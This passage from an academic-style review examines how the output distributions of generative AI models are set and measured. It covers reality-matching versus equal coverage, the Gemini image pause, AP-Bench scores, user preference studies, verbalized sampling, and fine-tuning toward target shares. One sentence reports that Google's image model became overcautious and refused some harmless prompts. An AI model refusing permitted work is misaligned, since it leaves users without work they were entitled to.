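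### World frequency

Van der Linden and colleagues credit *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) with a typology of three patterns. Outputs can match real shares (the reality model), exaggerate the real skew (the stereotype model) or give every group the same share (the balanced model). Some people defend the reality model as the target and others defend the balanced model, but exaggeration is usually a fault.

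The case for matching reality is clearest when outputs stand in for people. Synthetic staff records and simulated survey participants are useful only if their mix resembles the population they represent. Accuracy also matters to people who only look at the outputs. In 2013, Kay and colleagues compared Google image results for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. The image results slightly exaggerated the real gender ratios and slightly under-represented women, so an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% in its pictures. Showing people manipulated results shifted their estimates of the real proportions by about 7% on average. A model that misrepresents a profession may therefore give its users false beliefs about it.

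However, real shares partly result from past exclusion. The gender mix of chief executives reflects decades of unequal access to education, hiring and promotion. A model that reproduces this mix makes it look normal, and may help preserve it if pictures influence who applies for a job. For this reason, van der Linden and colleagues measure models against labour statistics as a descriptive baseline, not as an ideal.

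Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* that even accurate depictions can sustain harmful hierarchies, and that it is better to ask whether a depiction diminishes people's ability to take part in society as equals. They add that many groups have no stable boundaries, and that members disagree about what represents them truly. This second argument is stronger against claims about how a group lives or thinks than against figures such as the share of women among chief executives, which a survey can measure. Their standard of equal participation is also hard to express as a percentage.

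Some statistics would make bad targets even if they were exact. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) generated pictures of "a person suspected of a crime" but chose not to use arrest records as the target, because those records partly reflect whom the police stop and where.

World frequency also depends on which population is counted, and a short prompt rarely specifies one. A request for "a CEO" could mean any chief executive or one at a Fortune 500 company. The 33.0% figure covers chief executives in general, but only about 10% of those at Fortune 500 companies are women, according to Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*.

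### The user's request

A user who asks for a Black teacher or a medieval knight has already chosen some of the attributes, and a general target should not override that choice. Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app in February 2024, about three weeks after launch, because the app had overridden such choices.

In Google's statement, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", including prompts about particular historical settings, and some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025),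 in *Beyond Overcorrection*, mention pictures of racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes. Over time, the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

Raghavan's rule is a reasonable target for images of football players, but when applied to a prompt for a German soldier of 1943, it moved probability to outputs that were not legitimate. A target distribution can only divide probability among outputs that fit the prompt, so those outputs must be identified before their shares are set.

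Friedrich and colleagues built a benchmark, DivBench, to detect both too little variety and too much. Of its 60 prompts, 20 leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", 20 fix the gender, such as "pope", and 20 fix the race, such as "samurai". Precision is the share of attributes in the pictures that the prompt allows, and recall is the share of allowed attributes that appear in the pictures. Nearly all the image models had high precision, but many had low recall. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall but also inserted more inappropriate attributes. The best results came from asking a language model which attributes a prompt leaves open and rewriting the prompt accordingly, which raised both scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5. On these prompts, at least, a system could show more variety and still follow the prompt.

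People can disagree about which attributes a request fixes. DivBench treats depicting a woman as an error for "president of the United States" because no woman has held the office, but someone illustrating a novel might want a woman president. *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites the musical *Hamilton*, which won acclaim with people of colour playing the Founding Fathers.

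The bigger difficulty is that requests leave details out. "Create a CEO in the United States" does not mention gender, but the character will usually have one. Deferring to the user gives no reason to prefer 33% women to 50% or 100%, so in practice the model's defaults determine the proportion. Shaw and colleagues also doubt that users always have a complete intention for a tool to carry out. A tool that only reproduces what someone first pictured can entrench an assumption that the person never examined.

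### Equal coverage

Small groups are more likely to appear in a batch of outputs if the target is equal coverage rather than workforce shares. A batch of 100 nurse biographies that matched workforce shares would probably include no Native American or Alaska Native nurses. With equal coverage of seven racial groups, each group would appear about 14 times.

Evidence suggests that this visibility matters to people. In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), erasure was among the most prominent harms that users reported in response to Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person". The pictures they most often ranked near the top were among the least similar to the rest of the model's output. According to media research cited by Kay and colleagues, leaving a group out can hurt people by implying that their group is unimportant or powerless.

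Equal coverage is also the most efficient way to explore. A novelist looking for a setting gains little if the model suggests a hospital again and again. With seven equally likely categories, it takes about 18 draws on average to see all of them. If one category has a share of only 0.5%, it takes 200 draws on average just to see that one. The same prompt can call for variety in one respect and not in another. In an example from Dhingra, someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs a range of treatments but consistent facts about each drug.

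The weakness of equal coverage is that it depends on how someone draws the categories. Native American and Alaska Native nurses get 143 of 1,000 biographies under the nursing fact sheet's seven racial groups, but 125 under the eight in the US census table that Zheng and colleagues use. If an analyst split the table's "Asian" category into three, there would be ten categories and the combined Asian share would rise from 12.5% to 30%, even though the population hadn't changed. World frequency doesn't have this problem, because the smaller categories' shares still add up to the original share.

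Giving every category an equal share of the outputs also gives individual people unequal weight. In the census table, non-Hispanic White residents are 57.84% of the population and American Indian and Alaska Native residents are 0.68%. If the two categories have equal shares, each person in the smaller one counts about 85 times as much as each person in the larger one.

Finally, equal coverage can give a false picture of a real group. A reader who took the biographies as typical would conclude that one nurse in seven is Native American or Alaska Native, when the real figure is one in 200. That doesn't matter in a list of character ideas, but it would make a simulated workforce badly inaccurate.

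### Some chance for everything

World frequency and equal coverage both prescribe exact shares. A weaker requirement, which could be called minimal representativeness, is that every legitimate output should have some chance of appearing. Probability sampling in survey research is stricter because it gives each member of a population an equal as well as a non-zero chance of selection, according to *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (2024). In 1910, the statistician Arthur Bowley called a nearly equal chance the "first essential" of sampling, as *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) recounts.

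People who disagree about the other standards can still accept the requirement that every legitimate output have a nonzero probability. People disagree about whether men should be 12% or 50% of fictional nurses, but hardly anyone thinks they should be 0%. This requirement also rules out top-p truncation whenever it removes a legitimate option, such as a nurse on a ship.

Requiring only that every legitimate output be possible rules out very little, because a model without truncation already gives nearly every text some probability, however tiny. A useful requirement would set a minimum probability, but a single minimum for all categories becomes impossible as the number of categories grows. If each of the Disease Ontology's 11,872 entries had a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, the total would be at least 118.7%.

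A floor that is proportional to a comparator avoids this problem. If $P(g)$ is the comparator's share for group $g$ and $Q(g)$ is the model's, the requirement is

$$Q(g)\ \ge\ c\,P(g)\quad\text{for every group } g,\qquad 0<c<1$$

For groups that do not overlap, the floors add up to at most $c$, so a model can always meet all of them at once. With $c=0.5$ and workforce shares as the reference, at least 6% of a model's nurse biographies would be about men and at least 0.25% about Native American and Alaska Native nurses, and the model could distribute the other half of the probability freely. The rule is equivalent to a limit of $1-c$ on the diversity loss that Zameshina and colleagues defined for generated faces.

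Zheng and colleagues caution that a visibility floor alone does not define a target distribution. Someone still has to choose the groups, the thresholds and how to distribute the remaining probability. A proportional floor also needs a reference population, although the choice matters less. For example, a model that never depicts a male nurse fails whether the reference is the workforce or the resident population.

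### Four commitments behind a target

AP-Bench is the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built to make the reasons for a target explicit. Their argument concerns prompts that name a role and a place but leave demographic attributes open. Anyone who turns a comparator into a target for such prompts, they argue, takes on four commitments:

1. What the shares describe, and for what purpose. AP-Bench counts each invented main character once. Its purpose is to assess how models depict the present-day public world, as opposed to simulating a workforce or reconstructing history. No single character can be an error, because an invented person has no true gender or religion.
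2. Whose representation counts. The evaluator has to name a population and defend its relevance to the purpose. AP-Bench uses the residents of the place in the prompt.
3. How much weight each member of that population gets. AP-Bench gives everyone the same weight unless someone defends a reason for a difference.
4. Which data and categories supply the numbers. AP-Bench uses censuses, surveys and population estimates, and leaves out attributes that a country's sources do not cover well enough.

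The target follows from the second and third commitments by simple arithmetic. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of residents, $C_a$ is the subset in category $a$, and everyone has the weight $w$, then

$$P^*(a)=\frac{w\,|C_a|}{w\,|\mathcal{P}|}=\frac{|C_a|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

This is the category's share of the population. The role does not appear in the formula, so the target is the same for chief executives, nurses and cleaners. For 1,000 biographies of US nurses, it differs greatly from the workforce for men but hardly at all for Native American and Alaska Native nurses:

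| Target | Men | Native American and Alaska Native nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing workforce | 120 | 5 |
| Resident population | about 502 | about 7 |
| Equal categories | 500 | 125 or 143 |

When setting the target distribution for a small minority, the important choice is whether to count people or categories. For gender, the important choice is whether the target should depend on the role.

Zheng and colleagues prefer to match outputs to a country's residents rather than to current jobholders, because people have to attain a job. The makeup of an occupation combines the effects of schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and which of these effects are just cannot be determined from even accurate percentages. Living in a country does not depend on holding the job, so a target based on residents does not include these effects in the same way. They accept that a workforce simulation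 should use the workforce, but argue that anyone who uses labour statistics for other purposes needs to give a reason.

### Why residents?

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that the residents of a place are the people whose representation counts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this and that the prompt's wording does not imply it. There are at least three reasons to doubt that the premise can support a target of 49.8%.

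One problem is that their objection to labour statistics also applies to the census. They argue that the shares of real chief executives have no automatic authority because the model invents a character rather than sampling an actual worker. But the model does not sample an actual resident either, so it is unclear why census shares should have more authority.

The premise also supports less than the target requires. Zheng and colleagues infer from it that treating a group of residents as incompatible with a role needs a justification. A model that made 33% of its chief executives women would not treat women as incompatible with the role, so the premise alone supports something close to minimal representativeness. The exact share comes from the rule of equal weights, which assumes that nothing about the role is relevant to the weights.

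Age shows why this assumption is fragile. About a fifth of US residents are under 18, so applying the same rule to age would make about a fifth of fictional chief executives children. AP-Bench does not audit age, and its framework would let an evaluator exclude children for a good reason, the obvious one being that they do not run companies. But if evaluators can consider who is able to do a job, there is also a case for considering qualifications and experience, which are unevenly distributed partly because of past exclusion. Zheng and colleagues say that a target based on qualified people would need its own defence, but they do not show which of these facts should count.

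Their argument shows that labour statistics should not be the automatic standard. The resident population is one defensible target for stories that are not meant to depict occupations realistically. But the argument does not show that when a writer asks for a realistic chief executive, the model should produce a woman half the time.

### Six models and two comparators

AP-Bench covers 12 countries or territories, six roles, two formats and two ways of prompting, with 30 outputs for each combination. That makes 8,640 outputs per model and 51,840 in total. The main results come from prompts that required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Zheng and colleagues calculated the divergence from the resident population for each combination, then averaged the results for race, religion and sexual orientation. They left gender out of the average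 because the population data record sex. They then recalculated the scores for the same outputs, replacing the resident population with equal shares for every category.

| Model, closest to residents first | Divergence from residents | Divergence from equal categories | Difference between the two | Average change per cell, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.046 | 0.279 |
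| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.068 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.069 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.068 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.041 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.333 |

Divergences of 0.508 to 0.606 from the resident population are very large. A model that gave every character the same label, one that fits only a quarter of residents, would score 0.55. Sampling error cannot explain these values, since a model that matched the population exactly would almost always score below about 0.033.

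Switching the target between residents and equal categories changes the composite scores by only 0.04 to 0.07 and barely changes the ranking, with Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max swapping the last two places. Individual cells change far more, by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, but in opposite directions that largely cancel out. For race in the United States, for example, if every character in a cell were White, the divergence would be 0.25 from residents and 0.72 from equal categories. If every character were Asian, the divergences would be 0.84 and 0.72. The choice of target therefore matters much more for diagnosing what is wrong with a particular kind of output than for ranking these six models.

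These figures do not describe ordinary use, because few people ask for a character's religion and sexual orientation. When the prompts did not ask for these attributes, only gender could be compared across all six models, and its distribution diverged from that of residents by 0.116 to 0.291. In a preliminary test with another model, the share of women among characters also varied with language, at 68.4% in English and 43.2% in Chinese.

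### What users prefer

Richter and colleagues put this question to users in a pre-registered experiment with 719 people in the United States, a sample representative in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated 15 social statistics. Six were the share of men or women among chief executives, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners" (apparently the teachers), thieves and terrorists, and the other nine were included to disguise the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from one of the six categories, containing zero to ten women, and judged which mix was appropriate.

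In every category, the average answer leaned clearly towards the gender that participants believed to be in the majority. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, it did not differ significantly from participants' estimate of the real split. For the other three categories, it was closer to an even split than their estimate was. Participants thought 20% of chief executives were women, and on average they wanted about 34% in the pictures. They thought 24% of nurses were men and wanted roughly 35%. The results were similar for men and women, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes.

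In a regression, each 10-point increase in a participant's estimate of the share of men was associated with a 7-point increase in the share they preferred. The 7-point figure falls to 4.5 after controlling for whether a category is mostly male and whether it has a bad reputation.

Richter and colleagues conclude that users prefer pictures to reflect reality as they perceive it, but the individual answers are more mixed. Only 26% of participants chose exactly the proportion they had estimated, though many may have forgotten their estimate, and a third missed it by one person in ten. Five percent chose an even split, and 12% wanted the real minority to be in the majority. Another 14% chose ten people of the dominant gender, even though they knew the real group was mixed. These participants seem to think a good picture shows typical members of a group, which is the most extreme form of the stereotype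 model. Kay and colleagues had similarly found that people rate image results higher when they fit the stereotype of an occupation.

People's perceptions can also be far from the real figures. Participants estimated the share of male nurses at twice the 12% in the national survey and preferred a share nearly three times the survey figure, so a model that followed their preferences would not match the labour statistics. The experiment covered only gender, in one country, and only pictures of ten people together, whereas a user who requests a single portrait never sees a proportion. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that a preference does not establish what is ethically appropriate.

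### Letting the user declare a target

If no single standard suits every purpose, users can choose their own. Nizam and Davis built a system that lets users do this for image generators. They can request equal shares for each group, the groups' shares in a country or the world, or any other mix. For targets based on statistics, GPT-4o looks up the figures and records its sources and confidence. The system then divides the batch of $N$ pictures among more specific prompts. A group $i$ with target share $q_i$ gets $q_iN$ pictures, rounded to a whole number.

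Nizam and Davis tested the method on 30 occupations, with 50 pictures for each setting, and classified the faces by skin tone. Without the method, one light skin type accounted for 69% of the pictures of high-status occupations, and the two darkest types for less than 2%. With equal shares as the target, these figures became 27% and 30%. Two older methods that add descriptions or learned cues to the prompt overshot and made most faces dark. They say that asking for dark skin changes a picture much more than asking for light skin does. A developer could also train a model towards a chosen target, but this method works with any generator that accepts text.

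The rounding step excludes rare groups. In a batch of 50, a group with a target below 1% gets less than half a picture, which rounds to zero. A user who asked for realistic nurses would never see a Native American or Alaska Native nurse, however many batches the system produced. Choosing each picture's group at random, with the targets as probabilities, would fix this, but the mix of groups would vary more between batches.

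Asking users has other limits. GPT-4o may find the wrong statistics. A target expressed in racial categories is also hard to verify, because the test measures skin tone, which does not correspond exactly to race. Nizam and Davis warn that people could use the same controls to exclude a group on purpose. Many users will also declare no target, so the system still needs a default, and the question of which distribution to use remains.

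Shaw and colleagues let the user choose among interpretations instead of percentages. Their interface searches Wikipedia for controversies about the subject of a prompt, offers several competing depictions with reasons, and generates pictures only after the user picks one. In a study with 29 people, participants said that a picture had expanded their original idea 21% of the time with this interface, compared with 7% when the software silently rewrote prompts to be more diverse and 3% with an ordinary image generator. The results suggest that people accept variety more readily when they can see a reason for it and can refuse it, but the study is small and measures reflection rather than the quality of the resulting mix.

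### Many overlapping groups

A model can match the correct share of each attribute separately but still lose a combination of attributes. Suppose that half of a population are women and 20% of each gender are over 60. A model could depict 50% women and 20% people over 60 but make everyone over 60 a man. Women over 60 would then make up 0% of the outputs instead of 10%. Wei and colleagues found combinations of this kind missing from generated faces, and they conclude that measures based on one attribute may fail to capture such losses.

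Multi-group proportional representation addresses the problem by setting a target for every group in a collection $\mathcal{G}$, including overlapping ones such as women, older people and older women:

$$\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \big|Q(g)-P(g)\big|\ \le\ \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest gap allowed. The model in the example has a gap of zero for women and for older people but 10 percentage points for older women, so it fails at any $\alpha$ below 0.1.

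In a formal theory of generation, Peale and colleagues study the requirement that a generator match the groups' shares in the examples it has seen and eventually produce only valid new outputs. Versions of the requirement differ in how many distinct examples the generator may see before it has to succeed. A generator that meets the requirement also reproduces any imbalance in the training examples, because its outputs are compared with those examples.

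One advantage of proportional targets over equal ones is that they can't contradict each other if they all come from a single population, because that population satisfies them all. With equal targets, men, women and women over 60 might each have to make up a third of the outputs, which is impossible because men and women together would then account for only two-thirds. The proportions do need to come from one source that records the attributes together. Zheng and colleagues note that separate targets for two attributes do not provide a target for their combination, which is one reason AP-Bench does not test combinations.

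At its limit, the approach requires a proportionate match on every variable at once, which *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* calls the universal representativeness ideal. No finite batch can achieve it. If 12% of nurses are men, 0.5% are Native American or Alaska Native, and the two attributes are independent, then 0.06% belong to both groups. A thousand nurse biographies should include 0.6 such nurses on average, and a perfectly representative model would include none 55% of the time. Showing that a model had halved this share would take about 43,000 biographies.

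Even a tolerance $\alpha$ of one percentage point allows a model to drop every group with a share of 1% or less, including all Native American and Alaska Native nurses. To protect rare groups, the tolerance has to be relative to each group's share, as in the proportional floor.

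## Are missing outputs forgotten or only suppressed?

A developer who has chosen a target still needs to know whether the model can reach it. If a fine-tuned model writes 1,000 nurse biographies and none is set on a ship, such biographies may be either forgotten or suppressed. They are forgotten if fine-tuning erased what the base model had learned about ships' nurses, so that only new training or outside data can bring them back. They are suppressed if the model can still write them but gives them almost no probability when the prompt simply asks for a nurse.

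Counts from one prompt cannot distinguish forgotten outputs from suppressed ones. If a thousand biographies contain no ship, the ship's share is probably below 0.3% for that prompt, but its share under other prompts remains unknown. KnowSum's estimates of how many theorems a model can name have the same limit because they come from a single request for lists. Testing for forgetting requires several kinds of prompts.

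The most direct way to test whether a model has forgotten an output or only suppresses it is to ask for that output by name. If the model writes a good biography when someone asks for a nurse on a ship, it has not forgotten how to write one. This test is enough for attributes the analyst already has in mind, such as gender. It works badly for a rare theorem or disease because naming it in the prompt gives away the answer, so the analyst has to use requests that leave the answer open.

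Failure under every prompt is still weak evidence of forgetting. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), some models became much worse at solving math problems after further training, and nudging them to reason left at least half of the extra loss in place. Under their preregistered criterion, the researchers classified the ability as lost. They then trained the models briefly on the base model's own correct solutions to new problems, and the ability returned so quickly that they reclassified it as suppressed. Repeating this test with rare outputs would require a control, because training on biographies of ships' nurses, for example, could also teach the subject from scratch.

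### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, also proposed a workaround that needs no training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. The user can ask for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, or for responses from the tail, each with a probability below 0.10.

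Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model always gives its most likely answer, but that the form of that answer depends on the prompt. If the user asks for a joke about coffee, the answer is the most typical joke. If the user asks for five jokes, the answer is a list, and picking from it at random gives each joke an equal chance. If the user asks for jokes with probabilities, the answer is a distribution, which could match the base model's. Their proof of this last point sets the stated probabilities equal to the base model's, so it shows only that such an answer is possible. Experiments are needed to show whether models give it.

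In one experiment, researchers asked for the name of a US state and compared the answers with how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The table gives the KL divergence from these frequencies.

| Method | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One state per request, 500 requests | 16.16 | 14.89 |
| Lists of all states, averaged over 10 trials | 0.438 | 0.438 |
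| All states with stated probabilities, averaged over 10 trials | 0.122 | 0.132 |

The figures in the top row are hard to interpret. The divergence is infinite if the answers omit any state that the corpus contains, so values near 15 presumably depend on the tiny number the calculation uses in place of zero. The list is a better baseline. It names every state once and so gives Wyoming the same share as California. The divergence is about 70% lower with the stated probabilities than with the list.

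This is good evidence that the models can describe how often the states come up, but weaker evidence that they have recovered the base model's distribution. A model could assign California a high probability based on the state's size and fame, and the experiment did not compare the stated probabilities with samples from a base model. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept on a simple task.

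They also ran a broader test with 40 questions that each have at least 20 correct answers. They counted the answers given and ignored the stated probabilities. On average, 100 responses included 10% of the known correct answers with direct prompting, 64% with plain lists and 67% with verbalized sampling. The divergence from the corpus was 14.43, 4.27 and 3.50, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similar result with its own questions. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had given 93% of the correct ones when the prompt asked for all of them and 87% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling, at 94% compared with 92%.

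The probabilities seem to matter more in creative work. Human raters scored the variety within pairs of poems at 1.90 out of 4 for direct prompting, 2.07 for lists and 2.39 for verbalized sampling. For jokes, verbalized sampling scored 3.01, only slightly higher than lists at 2.93.

### Two-thirds of the base model's variety

The most direct evidence on suppression comes from Tulu 3, an open model family with a released version for each stage of fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems and measured the semantic diversity of the results. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference optimisation. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout. After preference optimisation, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with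 23.8% for direct prompting, and so recovered about 56% of what direct prompting had lost.

The model had retained at least that much of the variety. But overall spread does not show which kinds of output are present, so any particular rare kind of poem may still be missing.

Karouzos and colleagues seem to contradict it. They concluded from OLMo 3 that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining. However, their only inference-time test was making the Think models answer without reasoning, which supports the narrower claim that the cause lies in the weights.

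The narrower claim is compatible with the Tulu result. A model has a separate output distribution for every prompt, so fine-tuning can narrow the answers to "write a poem" while leaving a wider range for a prompt that asks for five poems with probabilities. The two studies conflict only over the general conclusion, where the Tulu result is evidence against Karouzos and colleagues. It is uncertain how strongly this evidence applies to OLMo 3, because Karouzos and colleagues studied models with seven billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as smaller ones. Running verbalized sampling on the OLMo 3 versions would settle the question, but neither study did this.

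Karouzos and colleagues are right that a user who types an ordinary request gets the narrow distribution, regardless of what a cleverer prompt could produce.

There are also signs that some of the loss extends beyond the model's default answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that fine-tuning makes models harder to steer with information in the prompt, and that more training pressure makes this worse, so prompts become less able to recover suppressed outputs. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some of the base model's original layers in fine-tuned models from three families. With the same verbalized-sampling prompt, the restored models gave more varied answers than the fine-tuned models without restored layers, and stayed highly accurate. Verbalized sampling alone had evidently not recovered everything the original weights could produce. Suppression and forgetting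 are therefore better understood as two ends of a scale, which runs from outputs that a new prompt can recover to outputs that require different weights.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

A model may give 12% as the probability that a nurse is male, yet make more or fewer than 12% of the nurses it writes about male. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) named this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap", and later work has found it repeatedly. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with human behaviour on nine tasks, general-purpose models tended to be more accurate when they estimated the human distribution directly than when they simulated people one at a time. Models trained on behavioural data showed the opposite pattern. For example, Centaur-70B ranked second on simulation and last on estimating distributions.

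*CogGym* (2026) found the usual gap in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the vast majority of its experiments, the model's repeated answers were further from the human distribution than its stated estimate was. But *CogGym* collected only 10 answers per question, and so few draws would give a rough distribution even from a perfect sampler.

Telling a model which proportions to produce does not make its outputs match them. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models for one of two outputs with a given probability, and their first answers behaved like a step function, jumping from one output to the other as the requested probability rose. A model that behaved this way would respond to a request for 12% men by writing only about women. When the models gave ten answers in a row, the average came closer to the request, but certain totals appeared far more often than they would with independent draws. The order of the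 options can also matter. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models asked to pick randomly among five game moves favoured "up", but tended to pick "left" and "right" when the list was reordered.

Anyone who wants outputs in the stated proportions should use an ordinary random number generator to pick each option with its stated probability, then have the model write it out. An audit should report stated and sampled shares separately, because a model can state the right shares and still fail to sample in those proportions.

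### Rare features inside image models

Researchers can also look for suppressed outputs in a model's internal activity. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues do this for image generators in *RAIGen* (2026), without choosing attributes in advance. They generate many images from one prompt, such as a request for a picture of a doctor, and record the model's internal representation of each. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these representations into separate features, to find which features are active in each image.

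Each feature gets a minority score. If $\nu_i$ is the share of pictures in which feature $i$ is active, and $d_i$ is how much the pictures that activate it most differ from the average picture, then

$$s_i = d_i\,(1-\nu_i)$$

with both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature with $\nu_i=0.05$ and $d_i=0.8$ scores 0.76. One that is just as rare but hardly distinctive, with $d_i=0.1$, scores about 0.1 and is probably noise. For doctors, the high-scoring features included female doctors and doctors in suits. Sreelatha and colleagues applied the method to three generations of Stable Diffusion and to FLUX.1-schnell, and could make the rare attributes more common by adding to the prompt.

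This shows that an image model can represent an attribute internally and still seldom depict it, but it cannot show that the model still represents an attribute missing from every picture. The definition of a minority attribute requires a probability above zero, on the assumption that the model does not represent an attribute with zero probability at all. This rules out the case of most interest here, an attribute that the model encodes but never depicts. The method also works from generated pictures, so each feature it finds was active in at least one of them.

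A high score also does not establish under-sampling, because the definition compares attributes only with one another, not with an outside reference. A doctor on a space station would count as a minority attribute even if the model depicted exactly the right number of them. Sreelatha and colleagues also found that when they suppressed the dominant attributes, the freed probability went to the minority attributes unevenly, so a repair that reduces a majority does not ensure that every minority gains.

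### Training towards chosen shares

If prompts are unreliable, a developer can change the model's default outputs by training it to match a desired distribution. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) did this for gender and occupation in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*. Their loss function is the KL divergence between the model's gender shares for each occupation and the desired shares, which are either equal or taken from US labour statistics. They tested the trained models on occupations left out of training. In three older models that fill in missing words, training almost eliminated the departure from equal shares and reduced the departure from real shares by 30% to 75%. In two Llama chat models, it reduced the departure from real shares by 50% to 62%.

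These figures come from scoring fixed sentences, such as template statements about a man or a woman in a given job, not from text the models wrote. By the sentence scores, the chat models had no bias relative to equal shares even before training. But when Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) collected outputs from one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, its gender shares were 34 to 36 percentage points away from equal on average.

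Jiang and colleagues' own method splits generation into two steps. The model first produces a special token that stands for an attribute, such as male or female, and training with a KL loss moves the probabilities of these tokens towards the target. The model then writes the text, and a second loss trains it to keep the text consistent with the token. They tested this on 39 British and American occupations, with 100 outputs for each. The table shows the average error for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points. The last column covers six targets, including equal shares by race and by positive, negative or neutral tone.

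| Method | Real gender shares, US | Equal gender shares, US | Average over six targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 13.0 | 30.6 | 26.7 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 23.1 | 40.9 | 31.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on examples in the target proportions | 24.7 | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 17.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Special tokens with KL loss | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.5 |

With direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, all four models in the study had an error of exactly 50.0 when the target was equal gender shares. An error that large is possible only if practically every output for an occupation has the same gender. This happened even though the training pairs preferred men and women equally often. Stating the target in the prompt also made the model trained this way worse, which fits the findings of *Failure to Mix*.

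Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did as well as the new method when the target was equal gender shares. Both were close to the best measurable result, because even a model with exactly equal shares would show an error of about 4 points by chance in samples of 100. The special tokens helped mainly when the target was real gender shares, which differ by occupation.

The remaining errors are large for rare groups. About 4% of US construction workers are women, according to the labour statistics that Jiang and colleagues cite. A model that left them out would have an error of only 4 points, less than half the average error in the table's best result for real shares. The test prompts also covered the same occupations as the training prompts, with different wording, so they do not test whether a model would apply the target to a new occupation.

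### Drawing the attributes from real data

In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) leave the generative model unchanged and use a separate program to control the proportions of its outputs. A language model compares small groups of real examples and lists the attributes on which they differ. It then labels the whole collection, which shows how often the attributes occur and in which combinations. For each new output, the program randomly samples a combination from these statistics, so a rare combination keeps its small chance of appearing. The generative model then produces text or an image to match.

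The researchers tested the method on weather reports, for which the right answer was known. GPT-5-mini wrote reports based on real 2016 weather in ten cities, and the researchers compared newly generated reports with the 2017 weather.

| Method | KL divergence from real weather | Share of real weather combinations that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.570 | 21% |
| Prompt with all the source reports | 0.394 | 24% |
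| *Mine, Sample, Render* | 0.181 | 68% |
| Drawing from the recorded 2016 weather | 0.150 | 83% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, since weather varies between years. *Mine, Sample, Render* achieved 93% of the possible reduction in KL divergence but only 76% of the possible gain in combinations. The combinations it still missed were therefore probably mostly rare ones, which each add little to the divergence. Showing the model every source report hardly increased the number of combinations, so giving it the right examples did not make it sample from them properly.

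The method also helped with simulated users. When GPT-5.5 played people asking for help with programming, it covered 63.5% of the types of behaviour found among real users. Adding ready-made personas lowered this to 58.5%, but Triaridis and colleagues raised it to 78.1% using attributes drawn from 600 real conversations. The gain was smaller for GPT-5-mini, from 46.5% to 56.5%.

These results show that the models could produce many of the missing variants when told to, which is evidence of suppression. They do not show that the models retained information about how common the variants are, because the frequencies came from the data. An attribute that never appears in that data stays missing from the outputs.

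### Right shares, wrong contents

A repair can hit its target and still fail the people it was meant to help. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) prove in *Equalized Generative Treatment* that a model can match every group's share exactly while modelling one group much worse than the others. If the shares $\pi_a$ are correct, the overall divergence between the real distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$ is just an average over the groups:

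$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a \pi_a\,D(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)$$

In their example with two equal groups, the overall divergence is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Both groups could have a divergence near 1, or one could have 0.02 and the other 1.98. The overall figure constrains small groups even less. If a group makes up 0.5% of the total and the model's version of it has nothing in common with the real one, it adds only $0.005\times 2 = 0.01$ to the overall divergence.

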